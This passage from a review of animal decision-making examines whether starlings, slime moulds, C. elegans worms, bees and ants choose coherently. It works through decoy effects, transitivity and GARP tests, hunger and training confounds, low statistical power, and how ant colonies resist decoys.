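Passing the test is weaker evidence. An animal that chooses at random passes easily, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. An animal with a true preference cycle that follows it in two thirds of trials and errs in the rest would produce the same figures as the supervisor and also pass. Regenwetter and his coauthors acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data as well, but they favor the simpler explanation unless someone produces a better one. They also simulated 1,000 choosers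 that violated the model in different ways. With 20 choices per pair, the test detected about 77% of them.

The result can also depend on which hypothesis has to be disproved. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* used two tests with opposite starting assumptions. One assumed random preferences and compared the flies' choices with 100,000 randomized preference networks. The other assumed transitivity and looked for evidence against it. A small experiment will tend to find no evidence of transitivity with the first test and no evidence of violations with the second, so using both guards against reading too much into either result.

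### Starlings that had eaten different amounts

Even perfectly measured choices can look incoherent if the animal's condition changes between them. Someone might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. This cycle isn't evidence of incoherence, because the person was hungry for the first choice and full for the others. An option's value is called state-dependent when it changes with the animal's condition.

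In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested whether hunger could produce a decoy effect in European starlings. The birds pecked coloured keys, each of which delivered a set amount of food after a set delay. A 60-second pause followed every reward.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, pause included |
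|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The amount of food per second of delay predicts starlings' preferences well. The large and quick options offer the same amount per second, and both decoys offer half as much. But a bird that regularly takes the slow decoy eats much more over a session than a bird that takes the small decoy. If its preferences then change, the cause could be the comparison with the decoy or the extra food.

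The experimenters first removed the decoys but kept the difference in food intake. Ten starlings chose between the large and quick options and also received free food, matching what one decoy or the other would have supplied if the bird had taken it at a quarter of its feeding opportunities. The birds generally preferred the large option, but this preference was significantly stronger when they got less free food, so intake alone was enough to change their preferences.

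Schuck-Paim and colleagues then tested the decoys with twelve more starlings, in two groups of six. The birds trained with the large option, the quick option and one decoy, and later trained again with the other decoy. One group got extra food to make up for the difference in food between the decoys, and the other did not. Without the extra food, preference for the large option was stronger in the small-decoy treatment, although this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The gap between treatments also widened during each session, as expected if it came from food building up in the birds. With intake equalized, they found no difference between the two treatments (p = 0.68).

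In all these choices, the birds had only the large and quick options. The experimenters also offered them all three options at once. When they compared two-option and three-option trials from the same treatment, the decoy made no detectable difference in either group. When they compared two-option trials from the small-decoy treatment with three-option trials from the slow-decoy treatment, the birds without extra food seemed to violate regularity. They chose the quick option more often even though they had one more option to choose from (p = 0.049). The odds between the large and quick options also shifted, which violates IIA. On its own, this second comparison would have suggested that starlings choose irrationally.

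The direction of the change is also a clue. Theories of the decoy effect predict that the slow decoy should make the large option more attractive, because the large option offers the same amount of food sooner. The birds instead favoured the large option more when they trained with the small decoy. Researchers usually count a shift in either direction as a sign of context-dependent preferences, so they could easily have missed this.

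Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest two reasons why well-fed starlings choose the large option less often. An extra unit of food may do more for a bird with low reserves, so a hungry bird loses more by choosing poorly and makes fewer poor choices. Well-fed birds may also be less motivated and pay less attention, and they were indeed slower to start pecking.

The experiment with free food is the most convincing part, because the effect was clear and no decoy was present. The decoy experiment is weaker because it had only six birds per group, so a real decoy effect at equal intake could have gone undetected. The analysis also tested each group separately, and finding an effect in only one group is weaker evidence than showing directly that the groups differ. However, later experiments that gave starlings more options did find their choices consistent.

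Schuck-Paim and colleagues think that differences in how much food the birds had obtained could explain some earlier reports of irrational choice. In one experiment, gray jays got used to choosing either between one raisin and three, or between one raisin and one. All the jays then chose between one raisin 0.3 m inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 m inside another. Going deeper presumably exposes a bird to more risk from predators. The jays used to single raisins were more willing to go deeper for three. The original study took this as a failure of IIA, but those jays had collected about 25 raisins during the earlier choices, compared with about 62 for the others, so they may have had more reason to take a risk for food. In a hummingbird experiment, the decoy flower supplied energy more slowly than the other two and received about a fifth of the visits, so the birds may have been hungrier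 when it was present.

Neither explanation has direct support, and it would be too easy to explain away every violation this way. Hungrier starlings favoured the larger, later reward, but in other experiments hungrier animals favoured the smaller, sooner one. If hunger can shift preferences in either direction, researchers can use it to explain almost any result after the fact. The only good test is to equalize the animals' state and see whether the violation disappears. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that it always would.

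### Why training is a problem

An experimenter can tell a person what each gamble pays, but a starling has to learn what a key delivers by pecking it and eating the food, often hundreds of times. Training therefore also feeds the animal, and different options feed it differently. It can also leave the animal short of a particular nutrient or change its expectations about what food will be available later. Experiments that instruct people mostly avoid these problems, so it is risky to compare their results directly with those from animals.

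Hunger can also affect learning, because animals often learn faster about rewards when they need them more. An option an animal meets while hungry may therefore be better known, and perhaps more attractive, than one it meets when full. While an animal is still learning, its preferences could shift in ways that look like incoherence. To reduce this problem, the starling experimenters gave the birds 20 sessions in each treatment, analysed only the last five, and checked that preferences were no longer drifting. Three birds across the experiments failed the check at some point, but leaving them out didn't change the results.

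Even after an animal has learned about its options, we should expect its choices to vary somewhat. Options in the wild can get better or worse, so an animal may benefit from continuing to try the poorer ones, as Rivalan's mice did with their water dispensers.

An animal's state, such as hunger, may affect how consistently it chooses as well as what it prefers. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* compared the food choices of six monkeys under three levels of access to food, and found that the monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry. So if we test one species hungry and another well fed, the first may seem more coherent only because it was hungry.

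### Small samples and missing results

Many animal experiments are so small that they would probably miss the effects they look for. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues estimated how common this is by combining 48 meta-analytic models from 28 papers on learning, memory and decision-making in animals. They took the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true effect, and corrected it where they found signs that small or early studies had exaggerated it. Then they calculated each study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that size.

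Average power was 17% before the correction and 9% after it. At 9%, only about one study in eleven would detect a real effect. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power* reports the same kind of calculation for ecology and evolution, with average power of 23% before correction and 15% after.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose a decoy really shifts choices by 4 percentage points, but an experiment is so small that only shifts of 12 points or more count as significant. Then every significant result will be at least three times the size of the true shift. After correcting for bias, Mizuno and colleagues estimate that significant results in animal cognition exaggerate the true effect almost eightfold on average, and that about 10% of them point in the wrong direction. Combining studies only partly solves the problem, since 18 of the 31 average effects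 that were significant at first lost their significance after the correction.

These figures cover animal cognition in general, and coherence experiments may be better or worse. The method also assumes that all the studies in a meta-analysis share one true effect, which is doubtful when they involve different species. An experiment with few animals can still measure each one precisely. In the decoy experiment, each starling made 70 choices between the large and quick options in the sessions analysed for each treatment. We can learn a lot about those 12 birds from that many choices, but much less about starlings in general.

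Unreported results could also bias a comparison between species. Since the standard theory predicts that decoys have no effect, experiments that find an effect are probably easier to publish, and species that showed none may be missing from the record. Some researchers also drop animals that fail to complete the task. This may remove the less capable individuals, whose choices would be especially useful for finding out whether capability and coherence are related. Repeating the experiments would help, but *Replications in Comparative Cognition* warns that researchers often lack the resources, that the estimates may be too noisy to compare, and that the animals in the two experiments may really behave differently.

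### A checklist for animal studies

- Did the researchers analyse each animal separately?
- Did they find a full preference cycle, or only a failure of strong stochastic transitivity?
- How often would an animal that chose at random pass the test?
- Did they check every possible cycle together, or only the one they expected?
- Had the animals eaten similar amounts of similar food before the choices being compared?
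- Had their preferences settled, or were they still learning?
- How many animals took part, how many did the researchers exclude, and has anyone repeated the result?
- If the study found no violation, was it large enough to detect one?

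## How coherent are slime moulds and worms?

Biologists have tested for coherent preferences in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no neurons. It spends most of its life as a spreading mat, a single cell with millions of nuclei. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes how it moves towards food. Each small region of the cell expands and contracts rhythmically. Food speeds up the rhythm nearby and makes the cell more fluid there, while light and some salts make it stiffer. Neighbouring regions synchronise their rhythms, the cell's contents flow towards the more fluid parts, and the rest of the mat follows.

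### Oatmeal in the light and in the dark

Bright light damages slime moulds, so experimenters can make them trade food against safety. In an experiment published in 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney offered well-fed and starved slime moulds oatmeal at three strengths, in the light or in the dark. When the slime moulds chose between two foods at a time, their preferences were transitive, meaning that they formed a single ranking.

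Slime moulds chose incoherently when Latty and Beekman added a decoy. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, without the decoy they went equally often to 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal under bright light. The decoy was 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is worse than 3% oatmeal in the dark. With all three on offer, about 80% of the slime moulds went to the 3% oatmeal and about 20% to the 5% oatmeal. The ratio between the two original foods shifted from 1:1 to about 4:1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The 3% oatmeal's share also rose from about 50% to about 80%, which violates regularity. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational* adds that the slime moulds that shifted had been starved.

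These percentages pool single choices by different slime moulds, but pooling can't explain a violation of regularity. Suppose each slime mould had its own fixed ranking of the three foods. Any that chose the 3% oatmeal from all three would also have chosen it over the 5% oatmeal alone. Adding the decoy could then lower the share that chose the 3% oatmeal or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. This holds as long as the slime moulds in the two tests were alike and there were enough of them. Differences in food intake, which explained the starlings' choices, are also a poor explanation here, because a slime mould needs no training and meets the decoy only when it chooses.

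Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, suggest a cause that doesn't involve comparing foods. When a slime mould reaches food, a tube forms along the route. Flowing fluid thickens the tube, and a thicker tube carries more fluid. In their model, commitment to each option builds up in this way and also decays at a steady rate. With one good option and two slightly poorer ones, the outcome depends on the strength of the flow. At one setting, 36% of the commitment goes to the best option and 32% to each of the others. At another, 96% goes to the best option, although a strong flow can also commit the slime mould to a poorer option that happens to get an early lead. The flow needed to commit firmly to one option rises with the number of options. A slime mould with a given flow might therefore commit firmly to one of two options but spread itself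 across three, so its preferences would appear to change.

This explains why preferences shifted, but it is weaker at explaining the direction of the shift. The model gives each option a single number for quality, so a decoy in the dark has the same effect as an equally poor one in the light. If the two original foods were exactly equal, a third would affect them equally. The model could produce an 80/20 split only if the two foods already differed slightly and feedback magnified the difference. Adding a weak food in the light would help separate the explanations. If slime moulds compare foods, they should then choose the 5% oatmeal more often.

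### Food at a price

*C. elegans* is a microscopic roundworm that eats bacteria in rotting fruit and plant stems. It has 302 neurons, which makes it one of the simplest animals tested. Katzen and colleagues gave it the most demanding test, GARP.

Researchers clamped each worm by the middle of its body in a tiny channel with two streams of liquid flowing side by side. One stream carried bacteria that worms grow well on, and the other carried bacteria that they grow a little more slowly on. The worm could swing its head between the streams. Worms swallow by contracting their throats, and electrodes counted these contractions, or "pumps", for 12 minutes.

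The worm spends pumps as a shopper spends dollars. Each pump takes in about the same volume of liquid, so if a stream contains twice as many bacteria, each bacterium costs half as many pumps:

price = 1 / density

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm makes 100 pumps, and that each pump brings in either 20 of the better bacteria or 10 of the worse ones. The worm could eat 2,000 of the better bacteria, 1,000 of the worse ones, or, if it divided its pumps equally, 1,000 of the better and 500 of the worse. These mixtures lie on a budget line, like the baskets of fruit that a shopper could buy for $8. Diluting one stream is like raising the price of that food, and diluting both is like cutting the worm's income.

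Katzen and colleagues used seven combinations of food densities, which gave seven budget lines. When both streams were equally dense, the worms did most of their pumping in the better food. As the better food became scarcer, they did a smaller share of their pumping there, and when it was scarce enough, they did most of it in the poorer food. The average choices contained no GARP violations, whether or not the worms had first had a day to learn about both foods.

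The consistency in this result is between averages, each taken over about 15 worms. Each worm faced only one combination of densities, because a longer experiment would have let it fill up and change its preferences. A single choice can't reveal an inconsistency, so the experiment did not test whether any individual worm was consistent. The worms also varied a lot in how much they pumped, so the analysis used the share of each worm's pumps that went to each food, as if all the worms had the same budget.

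Seven lines also give few opportunities for a contradiction. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser that divided its pumps at random would pass 87% of the time, so a perfectly consistent chooser is only about 1.15 times as likely to pass. Their random chooser made one choice on each line. If about 15 random worms were averaged on each line, the averages would all be close to an even split and would probably pass even more often.

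To answer this objection, they turned to a set of 11 budget lines that researchers often use with people, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. They predicted how worms would choose on these lines, without testing any, from a smooth curve fitted to the first experiment. The curve showed how the share of pumps used on the better food rose as each pump brought in relatively more of it. The predicted choices contained no violations, and when they added random variation, at least 98% of the simulated data sets still passed.

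But the predictions were bound to pass, as Katzen and colleagues themselves prove. Recall the shopper who contradicted themselves over apples and oranges. They spent $2 of their $8 on apples when apples were cheap, and $6 of it when apples were expensive. A chooser whose share never moves in this direction can't produce such a contradiction. To see why, let f be the share of pumps that goes to the better food. The amount of that food eaten is then

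h = f × d

where d is its density. Take two budget lines that cross, and call them A and B, with the better food relatively cheaper on B. Since the lines cross, a worm that spent everything on the better food would get more of it on B, so d is higher there. If f never falls when the food becomes relatively cheaper, f is at least as high on B too. The worm therefore eats more of the better food on B than on A. A direct violation would require it to eat more on A. With only two foods, ruling out direct violations is enough, so the worm satisfies GARP.

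The proof holds even if f never changes. A worm that ignored prices and always divided its pumps equally would pass, and so would a mechanical valve that opened wider towards the denser of two streams. The useful evidence in the experiment is the curve, which rose clearly, and chance doesn't explain the rise. It shows that worms, on average, trade quality against scarcity in an orderly way. It doesn't show that each worm has a utility function, and it covers only one pair of foods.

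It is also unclear what the worms were maximizing, if anything. A worm maximizing its total food, its intake of the better food, or its growth rate would have kept to one stream, except perhaps when the two were equally dense. But the worms consistently ate some of both. They might benefit from a mixed diet or from checking the other stream for something better, or they might be unable to stop swinging their heads.

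### A preference cycle among smells

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Shachar Iwanir and colleagues tested worms with smells and tastes instead of food. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with different attractants on opposite sides, and later counted the worms on each side. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were seven attractants at various doses and a plain liquid.

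Most of the results fit a single ranking. The experimenters scored each option by how well it attracted worms when the alternative was the plain liquid. In more than 85% of the pairs, the worms preferred the option with the higher score.

The 28 options make 3,276 possible triples, but many pairs had been tested only a few times, so just 351 triples could be classified with confidence. In 243 of these, the three options were different substances. These triples are more informative, since we would hardly expect a cycle among three doses of the same smell. About 3% of the 243, or roughly seven triples, formed full cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The 3% isn't a general rate for worms, because it depends on which substances the experimenters picked and leaves out triples where preferences were too weak or too poorly measured to classify.

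One of the cycles was robust. After adjusting the doses, Iwanir and colleagues repeated the test on 14 days. The worms clearly preferred trimethylthiazole (TT) to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to TT.

Like the three crows, a dish of worms could form a cycle because its members disagree with each other. To check this, the experimenters retested the few worms that had chosen TT over diacetyl. If these worms had really preferred TT, they should have chosen it again, but most chose diacetyl.

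This retest largely rules out the pooling explanation. Suppose every worm prefers diacetyl to TT and has transitive preferences. Then no worm can prefer both TT to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, because it would also have to prefer TT to diacetyl. The worms with the first preference and the worms with the second would be separate groups, so they couldn't both be majorities. But both were, so some individual worms must have been intransitive. The worms were also genetically identical and grew up in the same conditions, which makes it less likely that their preferences differed. However, worms that had just spent time near TT may have got used to the smell and found it less attractive the second time.

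The cycle seems to arise because some smells change how worms respond to others. When Iwanir and colleagues spread a little diacetyl through the air in the dish, TT attracted far fewer worms, and with a moderate amount the worms avoided TT. Spreading TT through the air did not make diacetyl less attractive. The invented attraction strengths below show how a one-way effect could produce a cycle.

| Smells in the dish | Attraction | Preferred |
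|---|---|---|
| TT and isoamyl alcohol | 4 and 3 | TT |
| Isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl | 3 and 2 | Isoamyl alcohol |
| Diacetyl and TT | 2 and 1 | Diacetyl |

TT scores 4 in the first row but only 1 in the last, where diacetyl is present. If TT had kept its score of 4, the worms would have ranked TT first, isoamyl alcohol second and diacetyl third. The real case is a little more complicated, because isoamyl alcohol on its own attracted worms more strongly than TT did, yet the worms chose TT when offered both. There was also a milder one-way effect between those two smells.

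Recordings from the worms' sensory neurons were consistent with this. A pair of neurons called AWC, whose activity makes worms turn, became more active when worms smelled TT with diacetyl in the background, but not when they smelled diacetyl with TT in the background. A worm that keeps turning away as it approaches TT tends to end up at the diacetyl instead.

### Adding a third smell

In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) tested IIA using smells chosen according to which neurons detect them. The two AWC neurons look alike, and both detect benzaldehyde and isoamyl alcohol, but only AWC-ON detects butanone and acetone, and only AWC-OFF detects pentanedione. A separate pair, AWA, detects pyrazine and diacetyl.

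The experimenters put a few hundred worms on a plate with two smells, then repeated this with a third smell added at various concentrations. The table lists some of the combinations.

| Original smells | Third smell | Which original smells share a neuron with the third? | Did the preference change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butanone, pentanedione | Benzaldehyde | Both | No |
| Pyrazine, diacetyl | Benzaldehyde | Neither | No |
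| Pentanedione, pyrazine | Butanone | Neither | No |
| Benzaldehyde, pyrazine | Butanone | Benzaldehyde | Yes |
| Benzaldehyde, pentanedione | Butanone | Benzaldehyde | Yes |
| Isoamyl alcohol, pyrazine | Butanone | Isoamyl alcohol | Yes |
| Benzaldehyde, pyrazine | Pentanedione | Benzaldehyde | No |

In most combinations, the third smell made no detectable difference. The worms violated IIA when the third smell shared a neuron with the more attractive of the original smells and not with the other. Their preference for the more attractive smell then weakened, and in some cases reversed. But this kind of overlap doesn't always cause a violation, as the last row shows. Pentanedione shares AWC-OFF with benzaldehyde and didn't change preferences, while butanone and acetone, which are detected by AWC-ON, did.

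To check whether the layout of the plate mattered, Cohen and colleagues mixed the third smell into the gel that covered the plate, so that worms could smell it everywhere but couldn't go to it. The worms' preference between the other two smells still changed. This also rules out the explanation that each worm had a fixed ranking and the odds in the whole group shifted only because butanone drew away the worms that liked benzaldehyde best, perhaps because the two smell somewhat alike. No worm could have left benzaldehyde for a smell it couldn't go to.

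Worms preferred a spot containing both benzaldehyde and butanone to a spot containing benzaldehyde alone. This rules out another possible explanation, that the two smells occur together in nature in something worth avoiding, which would make it sensible to avoid benzaldehyde when butanone is around. This kind of explanation has been less clearly ruled out for the cycle, because a background of diacetyl did make TT repellent.

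The strongest evidence that wiring is responsible comes from mutants that have two AWC-ON neurons and no AWC-OFF neuron. Cohen and colleagues predicted that smells detected by AWC-ON would disrupt these worms' preferences more. Acetone and butanone reversed the mutants' preferences at lower concentrations than in normal worms. Adding butanone to a choice between TT and pyrazine changed the mutants' preference but had no detectable effect on normal worms. Cohen and colleagues explain these results with a model in which neurons scale down their response to one smell when they detect others.

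### Passing one test and failing another

*C. elegans* satisfies GARP in one experiment, violates transitivity in another, and satisfies or violates IIA depending on the smells. These results are compatible. In the GARP experiment, every choice included the same two kinds of bacteria. If one of them changed how the worm responded to the other, it did so on all seven budget lines, and the effect would have looked only like a stronger or weaker taste for one food. In the transitivity experiment, TT was paired with isoamyl alcohol in one dish and diacetyl in another, so the same kind of interference could produce a cycle. GARP is the more thorough test in principle, but with two foods it can't detect this interference.

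The experimenters also chose their options differently. Katzen and colleagues tested one pair of foods. Iwanir and colleagues searched thousands of triples for likely cycles and then adjusted the doses in the most promising one, while Cohen and colleagues picked smells that they expected to interfere. Searching for incoherence like this tests whether an organism can be incoherent, but it usually makes the organism look less coherent than it would with randomly chosen options.

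It may also matter that the worms in the GARP experiment were eating. Katzen and colleagues expected consistent food choices because a worm's diet affects its growth and survival, whereas a drop of diacetyl contains no food. This would fit the idea that losses from inconsistent choices, rather than capability, keep preferences coherent, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be good evidence for it. A better test would offer worms three kinds of edible bacteria in pairs and look for cycles in their choices.

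### How little machinery does coherence need?

An organism can choose transitively just by moving towards the option that produces the strongest signal, because strengths on a single scale can't form a cycle. In a slime mould, the signal could be the speed of its contractions. Worms in the GARP experiment swallowed at about the same rate in both streams but kept their heads longer in the one they preferred. Katzen and colleagues suggest that a few sensory neurons could produce this behaviour by cutting short each swing of the head towards the worse food.

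So the strong form of the idea, that an organism has to be capable before it can be coherent, is false at least for simple choices. Interference between signals makes worms less coherent, and this doesn't depend on how many neurons they have. Cohen and colleagues wondered whether their first tests had used too few neurons for inconsistency to appear, so they added smells detected by a second pair of neurons, but the worms stayed consistent. The mutants had as many AWC neurons as normal worms but were less coherent. They can't smell pentanedione, so they are arguably a little less capable too, but the doubled AWC-ON neuron best explains their mistakes.

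Neurons are an imperfect measure of capability, since slime moulds can solve some problems without any. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) placed slime moulds between two strips that contained different amounts of food, a version of a gambler's choice between two slot machines. The slime moulds sampled both strips and combined what they had found to choose between them. The researchers compared ten rules with this behaviour. In the rule that fitted best, the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of food sites already found on it. This rule does almost as well as the best possible strategy, which is far harder to compute. However, a small amount of weak oatmeal badly misled the same species.

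These results don't rule out that greater capability makes an organism more coherent. The slime moulds and worms faced very simple choices, and a more capable animal might stay consistent in complicated choices where they would not. But if full cycles are as rare in other worm choices as they were among the triples that Iwanir and colleagues could classify, more capable animals could do only slightly better than worms on that test, though they could do much worse.

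## How coherent are bees and ants?

A honeybee has about a million neurons, some 3,000 times as many as *C. elegans*, and quickly learns which colours of flower contain nectar. Experimenters can therefore offer bees choices that involve a trade-off, such as between a flower with more nectar and one that is easier to reach. Ants are useful because a colony chooses a nest as a unit, so we can compare the choices of a group with those of its members.

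### A cycle among flowers

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir offered 15 honeybees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and how much sugar water they delivered. Three bees had cyclic preferences, preferring flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The choices of the other 12 were consistent with a fixed value for each flower.

Shafir's explanation was that bees compare flowers one feature at a time, without working out an overall value for each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each flower from A to D is 2 mm deeper than the one before and holds 1 microlitre more nectar, and that a bee takes the shallower flower unless the deeper one holds at least 3 microlitres more. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over D, because the differences in nectar are too small to matter. But D holds 3 microlitres more than A, so the bee will choose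 D over A.

The evidence that bees do this is suggestive at best. If any majority counts as a preference, a bee choosing at random would show this particular cycle one time in sixteen, so we'd expect about one such bee among 15 bees. Three or more would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, though less often if the majorities had to be large. The test also relied on an assumption about how the flowers ranked in value. As with the student's supervisor, a ranking that changed between visits could produce the same cycle, with majorities of up to 75% in all four pairs.

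### Decoy flowers

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, added a relatively unattractive third option, or decoy, to a choice between two others. In both species, relative preference shifted towards the original option that was more similar to the decoy, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Only the jays also violated regularity, by choosing the similar option more often than they had before. The honeybees made a smaller share of their visits to each original flower when the decoy was present, but the drop was larger for the dissimilar one, as in the 48/40/12 case in the earlier table.

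This makes the result for bees much weaker. The decoy may have drawn visits away from the dissimilar flower without changing how the bees compared the original two. That couldn't explain the jays' result, in which the similar option's share rose.

Bumblebees show a similar pattern in *Economic foraging in a floral marketplace* (Hemingway, DeVore and Muth, 2024), which used flowers that differed in how sweet their nectar was and how often they contained any.

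| Flower | Sugar in the nectar | How often it held nectar |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 50% | 50% |
| Reliable | 30% | 100% |
| Decoy for the sweet flower | 40% | 25% |
| Decoy for the reliable flower | 20% | 75% |

Each decoy was worse than its target in both sweetness and reliability but better than the other original flower in one of them. The experimenters let 55 bees choose between the sweet flowers and the reliable ones, then gave most of them a trial with only decoys, followed by a choice among all three types. A control group kept choosing between the original two.

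The reliable flower's decoy shifted bees from the sweet flower towards the reliable one, compared with the control group (p = 0.042). But the reliable flower's share of all visits fell slightly, so the bees violated IIA but not regularity. The sweet flower's decoy had no detectable effect.

To find out why only one decoy worked, Hemingway and colleagues tested 48 more bees with flowers that differed in just one respect. When choosing between 30% and 50% sugar, the control bees increasingly favoured the sweeter flower as they gained experience, but bees that had encountered a 20% flower in the meantime did not. When the flowers differed only in how often they held nectar, encountering a flower that was usually empty did not make bees choose the middle option more often.

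Hemingway and colleagues think the weak nectar made the medium nectar seem better by contrast. A bee can taste sugar within milliseconds but has to visit many flowers to learn how often one kind is full, so it may notice contrasts in sweetness more easily. This fits the first experiment, where the decoy that worked had the weakest nectar. The control bees may instead have learned more, because they had an extra trial with the two original flowers while the others visited decoys. But they had the same extra practice in the reliability test, and it gave them no such advantage there.

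### Empty flowers

A phantom decoy is an option that the animal can perceive but can't choose, like the smell mixed into the gel in the worm experiment. Because the animal can't choose it, the decoy can't change how often the animal picks each of the other options just by drawing choices away from one of them.

*Impact of empty flowers on foraging choice and movement within floral patches* (Forster, Middleton and colleagues, 2023) describes how Tan and colleagues tested this in eastern honeybees. The bees preferred concentrated, warm sugar water. They chose about equally between a concentrated but cool feeder and a weaker but warm one. Tan and colleagues then added a "phantom", a feeder that had earlier supplied concentrated, warm sugar water but was now empty. The bees shifted towards the warm feeder, which was more like the phantom than the cool one was. An unattractive phantom had no effect.

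Forster and colleagues tried something similar with 45 western honeybees and found no shift in preference. One flower had 50% sugar at the end of a long tube, and the other had 15% sugar in a short tube. The phantom, now empty, had earlier offered 50% sugar in a short tube. Bees chose the long tube on 41% of visits without the phantom and 35% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). The phantom did make bees give up sooner: they completed about 14 of their 20 visits on average, compared with 18 without it. But since the phantom matched one flower in sweetness and the other in tube length, it isn't clear which flower it should have made more attractive, and opposite effects in different bees could have cancelled out.

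Many plants keep old flowers that no longer produce nectar, and these might make the fresh flowers beside them look better to bees. Armand, Herrnberger and colleagues tested this idea in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (2026). They gave 92 bumblebees a choice between a blue and a purple flower head, each with ten small cups of sugar water. For 61 of the bees, one head also had two yellow cups of plain water. On the first trip, 26% of the bees' first landings were on yellow cups, but on later trips this fell below 1%. After six trips, each bee chose between the two heads with the yellow cups removed. The yellow cups had made no detectable difference to which head the bees visited first (p = 0.54).

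This test differs from the earlier ones, as Armand and colleagues acknowledge. The two heads were equally good, so there was no trade-off between them, and the worthless cups were part of one head, not a third option. The result therefore shows that bees can ignore empty flowers on a plant, but it is little evidence about whether a mediocre flower would change how they trade sweetness against effort. The final test was also rather insensitive because it used one choice per bee, and it could have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. The study estimated that bees went to purple first 38% of the time with no yellow cups, 53% when purple had them and 47% when blue had them.

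Armand and colleagues also reviewed the earlier experiments and concluded that nobody has clearly demonstrated a decoy effect in pollinators. They interpret Tan's phantom-decoy result as a shift in a few bees with no consistent effect across the group, and they don't count a shift in relative preference as a decoy effect unless the target flower also became more popular. That standard is close to requiring a violation of regularity, and they seem to be right that ordinary decoys haven't met it. IIA is a more demanding condition than regularity, and both honeybees and bumblebees have violated it, though not with every decoy.

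### Single ants and whole colonies

The only insect result that Armand and colleagues accept as a true decoy effect comes from *Temnothorax* ants, which prefer dark nests with small entrances. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) offered them a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. Ants that chose alone shifted towards whichever nest was better than the decoy nest they had visited, but whole colonies with the same options did not.

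Edwards and Pratt had already found that colonies resist decoys. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split about evenly between two nests, and adding a decoy, such as one that resembled the brighter nest but was even brighter, did not change the split. With 26 colonies, a small shift would be hard to detect. The two decoy treatments for single ants were also small, with 12 and 14 ants, but the ants' choices shifted enough to be detected.

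Pooling votes would not explain why colonies do better than single ants, because it removes random errors but makes shared errors worse. Suppose two nests are equally good, but a decoy gives each ant a 60% chance of favouring the bright one. If 101 ants voted, the bright nest would win about 98% of the time. A colony that compared nests this way would be more vulnerable to decoys than a single ant.

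### How a colony chooses

A colony avoids this problem because few of its ants compare nests at all. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* and *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* describe the process:

1. A scout finds a possible nest and inspects it.
2. If it seems suitable, she leads another ant there in a slow "tandem run". She waits before she starts recruiting, and the poorer the nest, the longer she waits.
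3. The recruit inspects the nest for herself and may then recruit others.
4. Once enough ants have gathered in the nest (a quorum), the scouts switch to carrying their nestmates and brood there, which is much faster.

Small differences in waiting time lead to large differences in the number of ants at each nest. Suppose a single scout finds each of two nests, and the group at the first doubles every 10 minutes while the group at the second doubles every 15. After an hour, there will be 64 ants at the first nest and 16 at the second. The first nest reaches its quorum sooner, and most of the colony moves there.

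The colony can therefore behave as though it had compared the nests. *T. curvispinosus* colonies reject a mediocre nest when a good one is available and accept the same nest when the alternative is worse. In a University of Bristol (2009) experiment with radio-tagged rock ants, colonies chose a good nest over a poor one without studying all their options, even though the good nest was nine times as far away.

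*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) proposes an even simpler rule for individual ants: accept a nest if it is good enough, and otherwise keep searching. Suppose ten ants have standards from 1 to 10. A nest of quality 7 will satisfy seven of them, and a nest of quality 4 will satisfy four. Adding a decoy of quality 2, which satisfies two, doesn't change how many ants would accept the other nests. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) reports that another ant species, *Myrmica kotokui*, chooses by this kind of mechanism.

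An ant on her own has to visit several nests before she can choose, so a decoy can distort her judgement. Most ants in a colony visit only one or a few. This division of work also protects colonies from the effects of having too many options. In a related species, isolated ants were much worse at picking a good nest when they had eight to choose from instead of two, while colonies did equally well with either number.

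This account of why colonies resist decoys is plausible but unproven. As *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes, individual ants can compare nests, and the threshold model shows only that they don't need to. A good test would be to make many ants in a colony visit the decoy before the move and see whether the colony's preference shifts.

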